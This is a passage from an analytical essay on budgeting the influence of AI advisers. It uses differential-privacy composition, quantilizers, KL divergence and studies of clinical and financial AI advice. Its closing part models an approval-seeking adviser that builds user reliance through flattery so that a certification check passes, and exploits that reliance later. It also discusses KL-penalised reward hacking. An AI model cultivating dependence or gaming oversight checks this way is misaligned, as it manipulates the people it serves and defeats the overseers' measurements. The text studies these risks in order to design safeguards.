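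For the authority, the corresponding condition is that each of the 600 streams of advice stays within its limit of 0.01 given everything the vendors have told other staff. Advanced composition then gives a total of about 1.3 with a δ of one in a million, which reduces the factor from 403 to 3.7. The optimal theorem limits the decision with a 10% baseline to about 15%. The vendors could still favour the same manufacturer in all 600 streams, as long as they generated each stream separately. If a vendor sent a single report to all 200 staff, this smaller total would not apply.

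## Why separate budgets can fail without collusion

Separate privacy budgets for each user of a database seem safe as long as the users do not share their answers, because each user then sees only what their own budget allows. *DProvDB* (2023) describes a system with one limit for each analyst and another for all of them together, and assumes that the law forbids the analysts to share answers. Kifer and colleagues describe contracts between research groups that rely on the same reasoning.

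Tholoniat, Caulfield and colleagues proved in *Big Bird* that this reasoning fails when new data depend on the answers other users received, or when a shared limit makes one user's access depend on what the others found. In both cases, a user can exceed their budget by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of other users. The paper studies a draft web standard for measuring advertising, but its proofs cover separate budgets in general.

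### A model with one hidden record

The model has several queriers, meaning people or companies that ask a system for statistics. They all ask about the same database. Each querier has a filter that stops at a limit of ε, and the system may also have a limit that covers everyone. At each step:

1. New records enter the database. They may depend on the answers that any of the queriers have received so far.
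2. Each querier chooses a question, using only the answers it has received itself. This rules out deliberate collusion.
3. The system answers if the querier's own filter and the shared limit both allow it. Otherwise it refuses.

A hidden bit decides whether one particular person's record goes into the database. Neither the queriers nor the process that generates new data can see the bit. A separate budget of ε is sound if, for every querier k and every set S of things that querier might see:

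| ln( P[Vₖ ∈ S | record absent] / P[Vₖ ∈ S | record present] ) | ≤ ε

Vₖ is everything querier k sees, including refusals. The condition is standard differential privacy, applied to one querier's view instead of to everyone's answers together.

### When new data depend on earlier answers

Data that accumulate over time often depend on earlier measurements. A film service may use noisy viewing figures to decide what to recommend, and what people then watch becomes new data. On a news site, a shoe shop and a hat shop may bid for the same advertising space, each using statistics it has already received. The winner's ad then becomes part of the visitor's browsing record, which affects later measurements for both shops.

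The first theorem shows how much can leak in this way. The proof constructs an example in which the data themselves pass on what other queriers learned. With eleven queriers and a limit of ε = 1 for each, it works as follows:

1. The database holds one record if the person is present and none if they are absent. Ten queriers each ask how many records there are and receive the count plus fresh Laplace noise. This uses up their budgets.
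2. One new record enters the database for each of the ten answers that is above ½. An answer is above ½ about 70% of the time if the person is present and 30% if they are absent, so on average seven new records enter in the first case and three in the second.
3. The eleventh querier now asks how many records there are, spending its whole budget of 1.

The eleventh querier's filter deducts 1 from the budget for this question because one person's record changes a count by one. But by now the average count is about 8 if the person is present and 3 if they are absent. The noisy answer is 11 or more about 6% of the time if the person is present, and only about once in 1,800 times if they are absent. The ratio of these probabilities is 107, but a budget of 1 should keep it below 2.72.

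Tholoniat and colleagues derive the general formula. With n other queriers, the eleventh querier's counterpart has a privacy loss of ε + nε′, where:

ε′ = ln[ (p + (1 − p)e^ε) / (pe^ε + 1 − p) ] and p = ½e^(−ε/2)

Here p is the probability that one of the first answers falls on the wrong side of ½. The formula gives these results:

| Separate limit (ε) | Excess for each other querier (ε′) | Privacy loss with ten others |
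|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 4.7 |

For small ε, the excess is roughly ε²/2 for each other querier, so it is much smaller under strict limits than under loose ones. These results are for the worst case, in which the new data track the earlier answers as closely as possible. Ordinary advertising data would probably leak less, but a differential privacy guarantee has to cover the worst case too. The theorem covers guarantees without a δ. For guarantees with one, the researchers expect the excess to grow with the square root of the number of queriers but have not proved it.

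Earlier proofs missed the problem because they considered either one querier or data that never change. *On the Differential Privacy and Interactivity of Privacy Sandbox Reports* (Ghazi, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) analysed Google's tools for measuring ads in Chrome. Its model allows an advertiser to read a report on the first day and change its prices on the second, which affects what people buy and therefore the next report. The paper proved that the privacy guarantee survives this, because once all the earlier answers are known, the two possible databases still differ by only one person's record. However, the model has a single adversary who sees every answer, while Google's tools served many advertising companies. In the example above, the eleventh querier never sees the first ten answers, so it cannot separate their effect on the data from the effect of the person's record.

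### When a refusal reveals something

The second theorem applies even if the data never change. It concerns systems that add a shared limit to the separate ones, usually as a precaution against collusion. The shared limit can pass information between queriers, because whether the system refuses one querier depends on how much the others have used.

Researchers have long known that refusals can leak information. Suppose a system gives exact answers about salaries but refuses any answer that would reveal one person's salary. It reports that the highest salary among Ann, Bob and Carl is $90,000, then refuses to give the higher of Ann's and Bob's. If that figure were also $90,000, the system would have given it, because nobody could tell which of the two earned it. The refusal therefore reveals that Carl earns $90,000. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) addressed this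 problem with systems whose refusals a user could predict from the questions asked and the answers already given, so that a refusal reveals nothing new.

A filter that serves a single querier can meet this standard, because its decisions depend only on what that querier has spent. A shared filter cannot, because no querier knows what the others have spent. The proof of the second theorem uses this difference. The following numbers fit its construction, with 19 queriers who each have a limit of 1 and a shared limit of 18.91:

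1. Eighteen queriers each spend 0.99 on a noisy count that shows whether the person is likely to be present.
2. The nineteenth spends 0.91 on the same question. The total is now 18.73, which leaves 0.18 of the shared budget.
3. Each of the eighteen whose answer was above ½ asks a follow-up question that costs 0.01.
4. The nineteenth tries to spend the last 0.09 of its own budget. If there were ten or more follow-up questions, too little of the shared budget is left, and the system refuses.

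The system refuses about 93% of the time if the person is present and 2% if they are absent, so a refusal is about 40 times as likely in the first case. The nineteenth querier's own first answer can contribute a further factor of about 2.5, so the combined factor can reach about 99, far above the 2.72 that a budget of 1 should allow.

At ε = 1, the theorem's general formula, n ≥ 4 ln 2 / (1 − e^(−ε/2))², requires at least 18 other queriers. But the leak can occur with only three. With a shared limit of 3.91, the same steps then make a refusal about 3.3 times as likely if the person is present, which alone exceeds the factor of 2.72 allowed at ε = 1. These examples use a shared limit just below the sum of the separate ones. A much lower shared limit would leave the other queriers less budget for their first questions, so their follow-ups would be a weaker sign that the person is present, and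 the construction would need more queriers.

None of the queriers has to intend this. Advertisers might all measure how many people saw an ad and ask for a detailed breakdown only if the number is high. If the system then refuses a newcomer's question, the newcomer could infer that the numbers were high.

Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, in *Differential Privacy Under Fire*, had already shown that a single querier could exploit a budget in a similar way. They wrote a query that used extra budget whenever it found a certain record, so the attacker only had to check how much budget was left. Their remedy was to calculate how much budget each query would use before running it. This does not prevent the leak in the second theorem, because the system there already knows how much budget every question will use, but whether the other queriers decide to ask a second question depends on the data.

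Hiding the refusals does not solve the problem either. Some systems keep a budget for each person and silently leave people out of an answer once their budgets run out. Tholoniat and colleagues adapted their proof to this case. Every querier except the last measures whether the person is present. If the answer is low, that querier uses up the budget of someone else in the database. Each querier is assigned a different person for this. The last querier counts those other people, and the number missing from the count indicates how many of the earlier answers were low.

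### When separate budgets are sound

Separate budgets do hold under what Tholoniat and colleagues call the siloing assumption, which has two parts:

- The data that each querier asks about must not depend on other queriers' results.
- A shared limit must never block a querier because of what other queriers found. This is true if nobody reaches the limit, for example, or if all the queriers fix their questions in advance.

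The researchers consider these conditions almost certainly unattainable in practice. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, agrees. Its draft standard *Attribution Level 1* (2026), which prompted the research, now describes both problems and gives the example of two competing advertisers. If one learns from its statistics how to make better ads, some people will buy from it instead of its competitor. This changes the competitor's data, but the competitor's budget does not account for the change. An operator could meet the second condition by removing the shared limit, but the researchers advise against this because it would weaken users' privacy.

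A global budget avoids both problems because it covers everything that all the queriers see, whether information reaches them through an answer, a change in the data or a refusal. The proof treats all the queriers as one adversary who sees every answer, and the guarantee holds for that adversary even if the data change over time. In the first example, the sum rule correctly limits the total loss for the eleven queriers to 11. The eleventh querier's loss of 4.7 is well within that total, though it exceeds the individual limit of 1.

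W3C points out that a global budget must be many times larger than each site's budget if many sites are to use the system, which makes it too loose to give meaningful protection alone. The draft standard therefore treats the separate budgets as the main protection and the global budget as a backstop. Tholoniat and colleagues rely more on the global budget and designed a manager to stop attackers from using it up. In their view, the separate budgets are useful for sharing out access, but users should not rely on them as privacy guarantees.

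*Budget Sharing for Multi-Analyst Differential Privacy* (Pujol, Wu and colleagues, 2020) takes a simpler approach, in which all the analysts submit their questions together and everyone receives all the answers under a single budget. Each analyst's share of the budget affects only how accurate their answers are. The system provides no separate guarantee about what each analyst can learn.

### Influence through shared documents

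No published theorem extends these results to AI advice, but the first result has a close counterpart there. An institution's documents resemble a database that grows over time. Some reflect a vendor's advice, and other departments and vendors later read them. A vendor can therefore influence a department that has never used it.

Suppose ten clinical teams in the health authority use vendor A, while the pharmacy department uses only vendor B. Vendor A has a separate limit of ε = 0.5 for each team. Each team writes a note on whether the authority should prefer a certain blood-pressure monitor. Each note has a 38% chance of favouring the monitor with vendor A at its baseline and a 62% chance with vendor A's real advice, which is the largest change the limit permits.

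Vendor B reads the ten notes and recommends the monitor to the pharmacy department if at least six favour it. If the teams reach their conclusions independently, vendor A's advice raises the chance of that recommendation from 13% to 69%. That is more than a fivefold increase, although the advice raised each team's chance of favouring the monitor by a factor of only 1.65. Vendor B would have applied the same rule without vendor A's advice, so it has not departed from its own baseline.

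The authority will miss this if it measures only the decisions that immediately follow vendor A's advice, because it will record ten modest shifts in the clinical teams and none in the pharmacy department. If it measures vendor A's messages, the total is 10 × 0.5 = 5, and this limit also covers the pharmacy department's decision. The limit holds however many documents and departments are in between, because the teams' notes, vendor B's recommendation and the final decision are all post-processing of vendor A's messages, as long as everyone would respond to the same text in the same way whether or not vendor A was at its baseline.

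A total of 5 is too loose to be useful, as with ten vendors at 0.5 each. The authority could instead set one limit of 0.5 for all of vendor A's messages together, whichever team receives them. The chance of a recommendation to the pharmacy department could then rise from 13% to about 22% at most.

This total could still omit two kinds of influence. One comes from old documents. If vendor A has a new budget of 0.5 each year and vendor B reads notes from the past three years, the relevant total for today's decision is 1.5, even though vendor A kept to its limit every year. The other comes from outside the institution. If vendor A also helped a national agency write its guidelines, the authority's staff may follow advice that vendor A shaped but never sent to them. The post-processing argument does not cover this, because it assumes that all the authority's other information would have been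 the same with vendor A at its baseline.

The second theorem suggests a further risk if the authority adopts a shared limit and stops taking advice once the vendors' combined total reaches it. Forceful advice from vendor A early in the month could use up the budget, so that vendor C's later warning about a faulty monitor never reaches the staff. Vendor A would then have influenced a decision on which it gave no advice. A total based on messages can cover this effect too, if the authority bases its decision to stop only on the recorded messages and applies the same rule whether or not vendor A is at its baseline.

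## Measuring one vendor's influence in units that can be added

An accountant can add up the influence of several vendors only if it measures all of them in the same unit. The likelihood-ratio limit ε is one candidate, and researchers have used several others. They disagree about which changes are large, as the table shows for three changes in the chance that the health authority makes a certain decision:

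| Change in probability | ε | Total variation | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 16.5% | 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.03 bits |
| From 10% to 100% | infinite | 0.9 | 3.3 bits |
| From one in a million to 1% | 9.2 | 0.01 | 0.12 bits |

The third change is the smallest by total variation, even though it makes the decision ten thousand times as likely. It is much larger than the first when measured by ε. The second change occurs when the authority always follows a firm recommendation, and no finite ε can describe it.

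### Likelihood ratios and quantilizers

Epsilons have the simplest addition rule, but ε limits falls in probability as well as rises. If a vendor always recommends monitor A, and its baseline policy would do so one time in ten, that recommendation becomes ten times as likely. But the chance of recommending any other monitor falls to zero, so the ratio of its baseline probability to its new one is infinite.

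An institution could limit only the rises. Jessica Taylor designed a kind of AI system with such a limit, the quantilizer, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in AI safety. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a baseline distribution of actions, such as the actions a human might take, and chooses in three steps:

1. Rank the actions by how well they are expected to serve the system's goal.
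2. Keep the best fraction q of the distribution.
3. Pick one of those at random, in proportion to its baseline probability.

No action is more than 1/q times as likely as under the baseline, so the expected harm from the system's mistakes is at most 1/q times the baseline's. This limit is 10 times the baseline's for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01.

These factors multiply across messages. If three vendors each send one message with q = 0.1, the combined limit is 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. A disastrous purchase that would happen once in 100,000 decisions at the baseline could then happen once in 100. To keep the combined factor at 10, each vendor would have to choose from the best 46% of its baseline advice rather than the best 10%. Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where a system makes many choices in a row.

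According to the online essay *when to use quantilization*, the guarantee assumes that an action's hidden effects, those missing from the system's stated goal, are harmful or neutral, and that their average harm at the baseline is limited. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only an exact copy of the baseline has a guarantee. A system also loses the guarantee if it ever takes an action the baseline would never take, so the guarantee does not cover a vendor that offers a completely new idea.

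Dropping the lower limit allows harmful omissions. If vendor C's baseline policy would warn the authority about a faulty monitor 5% of the time, a quantilizer could omit the warning every time and still satisfy the 1/q limit.

### The share of decisions changed

Total variation distance is easier to explain to an institution. A value of 0.1 means that no outcome's probability differs from the baseline by more than 10 percentage points. It is also closely related to reliance. In Oberman's model, a person follows the adviser in a fraction r of decisions and otherwise does what they would have done without it. The total variation for a single step is at most r, and it equals r if the adviser always recommends something the person would not have done. If the authority follows vendor A in 30% of its decisions, but two-thirds of those would have been the same anyway, vendor A has changed only 10%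 of the authority's decisions.

If vendors advise in turn, their limits combine as follows. Each vendor j has a limit rⱼ that holds whatever the others have said, so with probability at least 1 − rⱼ its message can be matched to the one it would have sent at its baseline. The chance that all the messages match is at least the product of these probabilities, and the combined total variation is therefore at most:

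1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₖ)

For three vendors at 0.1, this is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The simple sum, 30%, is also a valid limit and is easier for an accountant to use. Unlike the limits based on ratios, both limits work for definite answers and for recommendations that the baseline would never make.

Total variation has the weakness of treating all outcomes alike, however rare or serious. A limit of 0.01 allows a vendor complete control of one decision in a hundred. If the limit applies to the average over a year in which the authority makes 400 purchases, the vendor could dictate four of them, possibly the four largest. Applying the limit to each purchase separately would prevent the vendor from concentrating its influence, but every purchase could still have a 1% chance of an outcome that was impossible at the baseline. In differential privacy, this limit corresponds to ε = 0 and δ =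 0.01, whereas the earlier examples used a δ of one in a million.

Small effects also add up over long periods. Oberman uses a standard result for a process in which each step is worth between 0 and 1 and later steps count for less, by a factor γ per step. If the total variation at every step is at most κ, the total value can change by at most κ/(1 − γ)². For κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 100, which is also the maximum value of the whole process. A limit of 1% per step therefore guarantees nothing about the total, even if reliance does not grow.

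An institution would have to estimate total variation from samples, for example by testing how well a classifier can tell advised decisions from unadvised ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + total variation)/2, so with a total variation of 0.1 it would be right 55% of the time. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial that used a test of this kind on physicians' clinical notes. The classifier could barely tell whether a note came from a consultation with the chatbot or one without it (its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.57), and the trial found no significant difference in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is evidence against large changes, but a better classifier might have detected smaller ones.

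Another way is to repeat the same decision many times, which is practical when the recipient of the advice is an AI model. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) asks one model to choose between two labels, shows it another model's answer and asks again. The influence score is based on how much the probability of each label changes, measured over repeated runs. The paper totals shifts towards the other model's answer (influence) separately from shifts away from it (backfiring). An institution would also need separate totals, because a vendor that moves some officials towards its advice and others away from it could have an average effect of zero.

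### Bits of information

The third measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For messages m with probabilities P(m) in the real world and Q(m) at the baseline, it is:

D(P‖Q) = Σₘ P(m) log₂ [P(m)/Q(m)]

With a base-2 logarithm, the unit is bits. If a vendor's baseline policy would give an answer one time in ten and the vendor always gives it, the vendor uses log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. The answers it has stopped giving add nothing to the total, because they have zero weight in the average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 also uses 3.3 bits, and three of them together use about 10 bits.

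By the chain rule, the divergence of a whole conversation, measured in bits, is exactly the sum of the divergences of its messages. Each message's divergence is calculated given everything said before it and averaged over the conversations that actually occur. As with ε, the staff's own contributions add nothing, and the final decision's divergence cannot exceed the conversation's.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses bits to measure how hard it is to reverse a recommendation. The study gave AI systems business dilemmas and changed the context, for instance by adding that the company faced bankruptcy. If a system chooses its preferred option with probability p, the divergence between even odds and p is the smallest change that would end that preference. By the same formula, if the health authority would approve a monitor 90% of the time at the baseline, it is 0.74 bits away from even odds.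 A vendor with a limit of 0.25 bits could reduce that 90% to about 69%. Three such vendors have a combined limit of 0.75 bits, which is just enough to make rejection more likely than approval.

The formula gives an infinite answer if the system chose the same option in every trial. In that case, the study replaces 100% with the lower end of a statistical confidence interval. This keeps the result finite but makes it depend on the number of trials. The distance to even odds would be about 0.4 bits after 20 identical answers and 1.4 bits after 100.

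Pinsker's inequality also converts a limit in bits into a limit on total variation. If a vendor uses at most 0.029 bits, its total variation is at most 10%. Three such vendors together use at most 0.087 bits, which limits their combined total variation to 17.3% instead of 27.1%. The improvement is similar to that of advanced composition, because the limit grows with the square root of the number of vendors.

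However, an average can hide rare extremes. Suppose a vendor raises the chance of a disastrous recommendation from one in a billion to one in a thousand and otherwise keeps to its baseline. The disaster becomes a million times as likely, but the change uses less than 0.02 bits. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a related result about training AI systems to maximise an imperfect score while penalising their KL divergence from a base policy. If the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not extremely rare, a system can achieve an arbitrarily high score while being barely more useful than the base policy. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, the penalty works as intended. An institution rarely knows which case applies to its decisions.

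### Distance accumulated over time

The measures so far compare messages or decisions. Kanwal and Tran's budget B instead sums the gap between a person's preferences and the baseline at each step. For a health authority, the relevant preference might be how many points out of 100 its officials give to a monitor's price.

The total depends on how long a change lasts. If a vendor raises the weight on price by 2 points in January and the change lasts all year, the twelve monthly gaps of 2 add up to 24. The same change made in December adds up to 2. This is reasonable if a lasting change affects more decisions, but B therefore does not measure how far preferences have moved by the end of the year.

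Kanwal and Tran also present the per-step maximum as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the gap from the baseline at each step. If the maximum is 5 points, the weight on price could go from 5 points above the baseline to 5 points below it in one step. Because the formula compares expected preferences, it can also miss large effects. A vendor equally likely to raise or lower the weight by 10 points would have a measured influence of zero.

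Kanwal and Tran do not give a rule for several AI systems, but one follows if the measure satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Switching the three vendors from baseline to real advice one at a time moves the authority from one state to the other in three steps, and the distance between the two states is at most the sum of the steps. Each vendor's limit must hold regardless of which other vendors have already been switched. Among the measures that Kanwal and Tran suggest, Euclidean and Wasserstein distances satisfy the inequality. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, satisfies it only if its square root is used.

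They also suggest comparing people's choices in a fixed decision context when nobody can observe their preferences directly. The authority could ask its officials to decide on the same hypothetical purchase every few months. Their choices would show any change in priorities, but not which vendor caused it.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists have measured influence for decades in judge–advisor experiments, in which someone makes an estimate, receives advice and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the shift towards the advice divided by the initial gap:

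weight = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

If a vendor suggests $60 for a monitor and an official who would otherwise have paid $40 settles on $48, the weight is 8/20, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the official adopted it completely.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 400 employees in South Korea with workplace pensions. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their choice, with a bonus that depended on performance. Of the 81% who revised, nearly all moved towards the recommendation, typically by about half the suggested adjustment. This implies that participants overall gave the recommendation an average weight of roughly 0.4.

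The experiment also measured pass-through, which is closer to what an influence budget needs. Choi and colleagues randomly assigned participants an aggressive or a conservative recommendation, and about 37% of the difference between the two appeared in the final portfolios. Pass-through counts only the effect of the recommendation's content, while weight of advice can also include changes that people would have made on second thoughts whichever recommendation they saw. An institution could measure a vendor's influence this way by giving some staff the vendor's real advice and others the baseline advice, then comparing their decisions.

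Weights measured separately do not add. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, asked 69 participants to forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a city grant. They described one source of advice as the city's own AI system and another as an outside personal AI, though they had fixed both sets of recommendations in advance. The weights were:

| | Each AI alone | Both together |
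|---|---|---|
| City's AI | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Participant's own forecast | 0.35 or 0.45 | 0.35 |

Adding the separate weights gives 1.20, which would leave a negative weight for the participant's own judgement. When both AIs gave advice, their combined weight was 0.65. The tasks also differed between conditions, so the second adviser may not account for the whole change.

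When both sources are present, their effects on a forecast can be added. If the initial forecast is 500, the city's AI forecasts 600 and the personal AI forecasts 700, the weights give shifts of 37 and 56, for a final forecast of 593. An accountant should therefore record the shifts, in the units of the decision, rather than the weights.

The method of calculation also affects the results. The figures in the table come from fitting one set of weights to all the forecasts, which gives more importance to large gaps. When Liu and Sinchaisri instead averaged each participant's weight of advice, the single-source results were 0.38 for the city's AI and 0.41 for the personal AI, which reversed the order.

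Weight of advice is undefined if the advice matches the initial answer, though such advice may make someone more confident or stop them from looking further. It also requires an initial answer that the AI has not affected, which an official who begins with vendor A's summary does not have. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) obtained such answers from 372 Danish primary care physicians, who made decisions about written cases before and after receiving a diagnostic signal.

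### What experiments on professional decisions have measured

Many studies report how often professionals follow AI advice, which can be very different from how often the advice changes their decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a study in which judges followed the recommendations of a pretrial risk assessment 70% of the time. That figure includes every case in which the judge would have made the same decision without the recommendation. In another study the review cites, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

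A trial in primary care shows a similar gap. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on 1,000 cases in which a language model had given a serious alert about a clinician's notes. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. But the trial found no difference between its two arms in correct antibiotic use or incorrect antimalarial prescribing. The estimates were imprecise. The odds of correct antibiotic use with the AI could have been from half to one and a half times the odds without it, so the trial does not rule out a substantial influence on prescribing.

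Average figures can also understate the influence of bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters, which suggests fairly modest influence. However, the final notes included the system's harmful recommendation in 67 (58%) of the 115 encounters where it made one. The study reviewed past records, so it could not compare the final notes with what the clinicians would have written without the system.

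In an experiment with 27 radiologists, the effect of wrong advice was larger still. The radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

| Experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
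| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the two sets of mammograms were equally difficult, these differences imply a total variation, relative to correct suggestions, of at least 0.60 for the inexperienced radiologists and 0.37 for the most experienced. Only 12 of the last 40 mammograms had wrong suggestions, so the average over all 40 would be much smaller.

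Advice may also affect options it never mentions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tests for this by arranging possible treatments in a grid and comparing critical care physicians who saw AI advice with others who did not. It counts separately the treatments the AI mentioned, those next to them in the grid, and the rest. A count of accepted recommendations would include only the first group. Oberman's reliance share has the same limitation, because the model excludes cases where someone uses the advice to form a different plan.

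Influence can come from an AI system that the institution did not hire. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese public hospital. The researchers randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before they saw a physician. Clinical decisions shifted toward the chatbot's advice, though it had advised only the patients. A ledger of the hospital's own vendors would not have included this influence.

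### The baseline is a choice

Critics could object that the choice of baseline determines the result. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) shows how much it can matter. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share choosing it by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund reduced that share by almost 30 points.

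| | Baseline: no promotion | Baseline: a chatbot promoting the better fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot promoting the better fund | about 0.2 | 0 |
| Chatbot promoting the worse fund | about 0.3 | about 0.5 |

When the baseline is no promotion, the good and bad chatbots appear to have fairly similar amounts of influence. The second baseline separates them clearly, but to use it, someone has to know which fund is better.

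A vendor that chooses its own baseline could also understate its influence. If it compares each year's product with the previous year's, and each version moves the authority 2 points further towards one manufacturer, every annual report will show 2 points, even when the total reaches 10 after five years. Kanwal and Tran note that existing preferences may include harms such as discrimination, so a baseline built from the institution's past decisions could include them too. If the authority has long neglected a poor district, this baseline would count advice to correct the neglect as influence.

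These problems do not make measurement arbitrary if the authority fixes one baseline in advance and applies it to every vendor. The authority can also check how much its choice matters by measuring the distance between possible baselines. If two are within 0.05 of each other in total variation, switching between them changes any vendor's measured influence by at most 0.05. The same rule holds for ε, but not for bits, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. In the fund experiment, the two baselines are about 0.2 apart, and switching between them changes the bad chatbot's measured influence by about 0.2.

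### Good advice is influence too

An influence budget may also discourage the advice an institution most needs. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) point out in *The Value of AI Advice* that advice can improve an expert's judgement only by contradicting it. In the Kenyan clinics, a simple count of changes would not distinguish the 67 harmful recommendations in the final notes from the 118 encounters in which clinicians fully removed a risk from their original notes.

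Measuring a vendor's influence against a baseline of competent, disinterested advice would avoid counting ordinary corrections, but it would still penalise a vendor that is better than the reference adviser. If vendor A finds a flaw in a trial that every competent human reader would have missed, its warning counts as a large departure from the baseline.

Exempting accurate advice would not be safe either, because accurate advice can make decisions worse. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) proves this for a decision maker who can pay for more information after hearing from an AI. In the paper's example, a patient has a 30% chance of being at low risk, a 60% chance of having a condition that makes treatment harmful and a 10% chance of being severely ill, and treatment is worth 1, −3 and 3 respectively. Without the AI, the clinician orders tests before deciding. Some accurate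 AI signals make the clinician confident enough to skip the tests, which saves the cost of testing but makes treatment decisions worse on average. The paper also proves that this cannot happen when there are only two possible states.

A limit on likelihood ratios can restrict harm more than it restricts help. Suppose the quality of a vendor's baseline recommendations follows a normal distribution. The best 10% then average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the best 1% about 2.7. A quantilizer that switches from sampling the best 10% to sampling the best 1% gains less than one standard deviation in quality, while the limit on its expected harm becomes ten times looser. A fairly strict limit can therefore preserve much of the benefit if good answers are reasonably common at the baseline, though it would still block rare discoveries.

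For such cases, the authority could use its limit to trigger a review instead of rejecting the advice. Work by Wolczynski and colleagues suggests that the review might measure how much the advice improves on the expert's own decision, minus the cost of the time the expert spends on it. If vendor A's warning about the trial exceeded the limit, the authority's staff would have to check the flaw themselves before acting on it.

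## How reliance grows after a limit has been certified

A vendor can pass a test of its influence when a contract begins and have far more influence a year later, even if its product has not changed. Staff who find the advice useful check it less and follow it more often. Oberman built a mathematical model of this to find out which safeguards still work once reliance can grow. His example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later follows every turn and could not find the route alone.

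### A model in which messages change reliance

The model proceeds in rounds. In each one, the adviser sends a message, and the person follows it with probability r, the reliance share:

P(outcome) = (1 − r) × P(outcome if they act on their own) + r × P(outcome if they follow the advice)

The message also changes r for the next round:

rₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)rₜ + η(1 − rₜ)

Here η measures how strongly the message builds reliance. It is zero for a plain answer and higher for one that flatters the person or encourages dependence. Disuse lowers r by a fraction δ per round. If r = 0.2, η = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the next value of r is 0.198 + 0.04 = 0.238. Growth slows as r rises because less behaviour remains that is not already reliant. If every message has the same η, r approaches η/(η + δ), or 83% with these numbers.

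Oberman then asks when an adviser would gain by building reliance, if its only reward is the person's approval. Approval has two parts, the quality of the message and a bonus of αr, because people who already rely on an adviser question it less and rate the same answer more highly. A reliance-building message is slightly less useful than a plain answer, so it loses c of approval in its own round. In return, if r starts at zero, it raises r by η and earns a bonus in every later round. Each round counts for γ times as much as the one before, so the bonuses are worth αηγ/(1 − γ(1 − δ)) in total. They exceed the cost c when γ is above this threshold:

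γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

A less patient adviser, with γ below the threshold, does best by always giving plain answers. In Oberman's worked example, α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and reliance does not fade, which puts the threshold at about 0.909. If γ = 0.95, the adviser gives up 0.1 by sending the first reliance-building message and eventually gains 0.19 from it. The best strategy is to build reliance at the start and stop when too little remains to be gained, which here happens after 64 such messages, when r reaches 47%. If γ = 0.99, the adviser continues until r is about 90%. Oberman compares this to a firm that charges low prices to win customers who will find it costly to switch, and then raises its prices.

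Short sessions can remove the adviser's incentive to build reliance if r returns to zero at the end of each session. In a session of 15 rounds, a reliance-building message sent in the first round gains the adviser 0.097 over the 14 later rounds. This is just below the 0.1 the adviser gives up by sending it, so the best strategy never uses one. A sixteenth round raises the gain to 0.102, which makes the message worth sending. The adviser then sends only one such message in the 16 rounds, and r reaches 1%. For 30 rounds, the same calculation gives 12 messages and a reliance of 11%.

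These results describe the best strategy for a given reward, but they do not show that training on approval would produce a system that follows it. They also assume that reliance-building messages lose some approval at first, which may not be true. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with the AI assistant Claude that could lead them to form false beliefs or hand over personal judgements and decisions. This finding does not directly measure c, but if c were zero, the threshold would also be zero, and even a two-round session would be long enough to make building reliance worthwhile.

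### Why a check at deployment never fails

Suppose the health authority certifies vendor B when staff follow 5% of its advice. The certificate also requires that no message change the probability of any action or outcome by more than the current reliance share, r, which is a limit on total variation distance. Oberman proves that every possible message passes this check. Staff ignore the vendor with probability 1 − r, so no message can change a probability by more than r. If r later rises to 47%, the check will permit changes of up to 47 percentage points.

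Fixing the limit at 5 points would not solve the problem, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway. Vendor B could spend a year agreeing with officials in flattering terms without changing a single decision. By the end of the year, the officials might follow 47% of its recommendations, so if it then recommended something they would not have chosen, it would have a 47% chance of success. An accountant that recorded only changed decisions would have shown no influence until then, so it would need to record r as well.

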